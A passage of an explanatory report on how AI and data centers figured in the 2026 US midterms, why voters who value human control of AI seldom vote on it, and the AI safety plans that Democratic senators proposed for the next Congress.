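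Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centers hurt Republicans because Trump was almost alone among national politicians in praising them. But it also mentions a finding that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centers, which left Democrats with less to attack. That is plausible, but it may also be that Democrats used the issue most in districts that were hard for them to win anyway.

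*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups funded by the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories. One such group, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million from backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and other investors, and supported candidates in both parties. Voters may have disliked the source of the money, or the groups may have backed too many Republicans in a bad year for the party.

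### Why people don't vote on an aim they call highly important

Eight in 10 adults can call human control highly important without many of them voting on it. An issue changes a vote only if the voter cares about it, believes the candidates differ on it, and hasn't already decided for other reasons.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 out of 100 voters rate human control highly, and a quarter of those 80 see a difference between the candidates. If 17 of those 20 would have chosen the same candidate anyway because of prices or party loyalty, the issue changes 3 votes. Voters' failure to see a difference is clearly a real obstacle, since most adults in the AP-NORC poll didn't favor either party on AI.

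The CBS News exit polls illustrate the third condition. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. On a local ballot measure, voters could oppose a data center without having to vote against the party or candidate they preferred.

Three votes in 100 can still decide a close race. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so 3 switches in 100 change it by 6 points. Lundry reports that Sherrod Brown won his Ohio Senate race by about 5 points after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". The ads could have decided the race, but only if nearly all of those 3 in 100 voters would otherwise have backed his opponent, and Democrats did well almost everywhere that year.

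Politicians can also respond to an issue that few people vote on. In the Cygnal poll, AI came last among the reasons for people's votes. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A senator who sees those answers has little to fear from supporting a safety law, and may worry about being blamed for blocking it if something goes wrong.

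### What the next Congress may do

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats see the pace of AI development, which most adults consider too fast, as a reason to act. In November, Senate Democrats were already debating how to act quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

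AI also became an issue in the Senate Democrats' leadership contest. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for an AI plan on their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of AI, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and a special Senate committee. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the process. Such a ban would protect human control much more directly than anything in the three state laws.

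Van Hollen's reply included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also proposed stronger export controls, action on the costs of data centers, and a joint committee of both parties. Bernie Sanders wants to go further by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The attention to safety in these plans fits the public's highest priority, but workers get less attention. Hickenlooper's letter mentions young people who can't get a first job, but none of the policies it lists are specifically for them.

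Congress will find it easier to investigate than to pass laws, because the majority in either house can issue subpoenas without the president's approval. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that members have announced. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for House speaker, has promised an inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports.

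A new law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need at least 4 Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate on a bill, and at least 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto.

He might accept the enforceable safety rules Democrats want in exchange for preempting state laws, since he has wanted a single national standard since 2025. According to Transformer, the election made strong AI legislation much more likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also considers a federal standard possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive. If the two sides can't agree on a trade, New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect in January, and companies will have to follow them unless a court blocks them.
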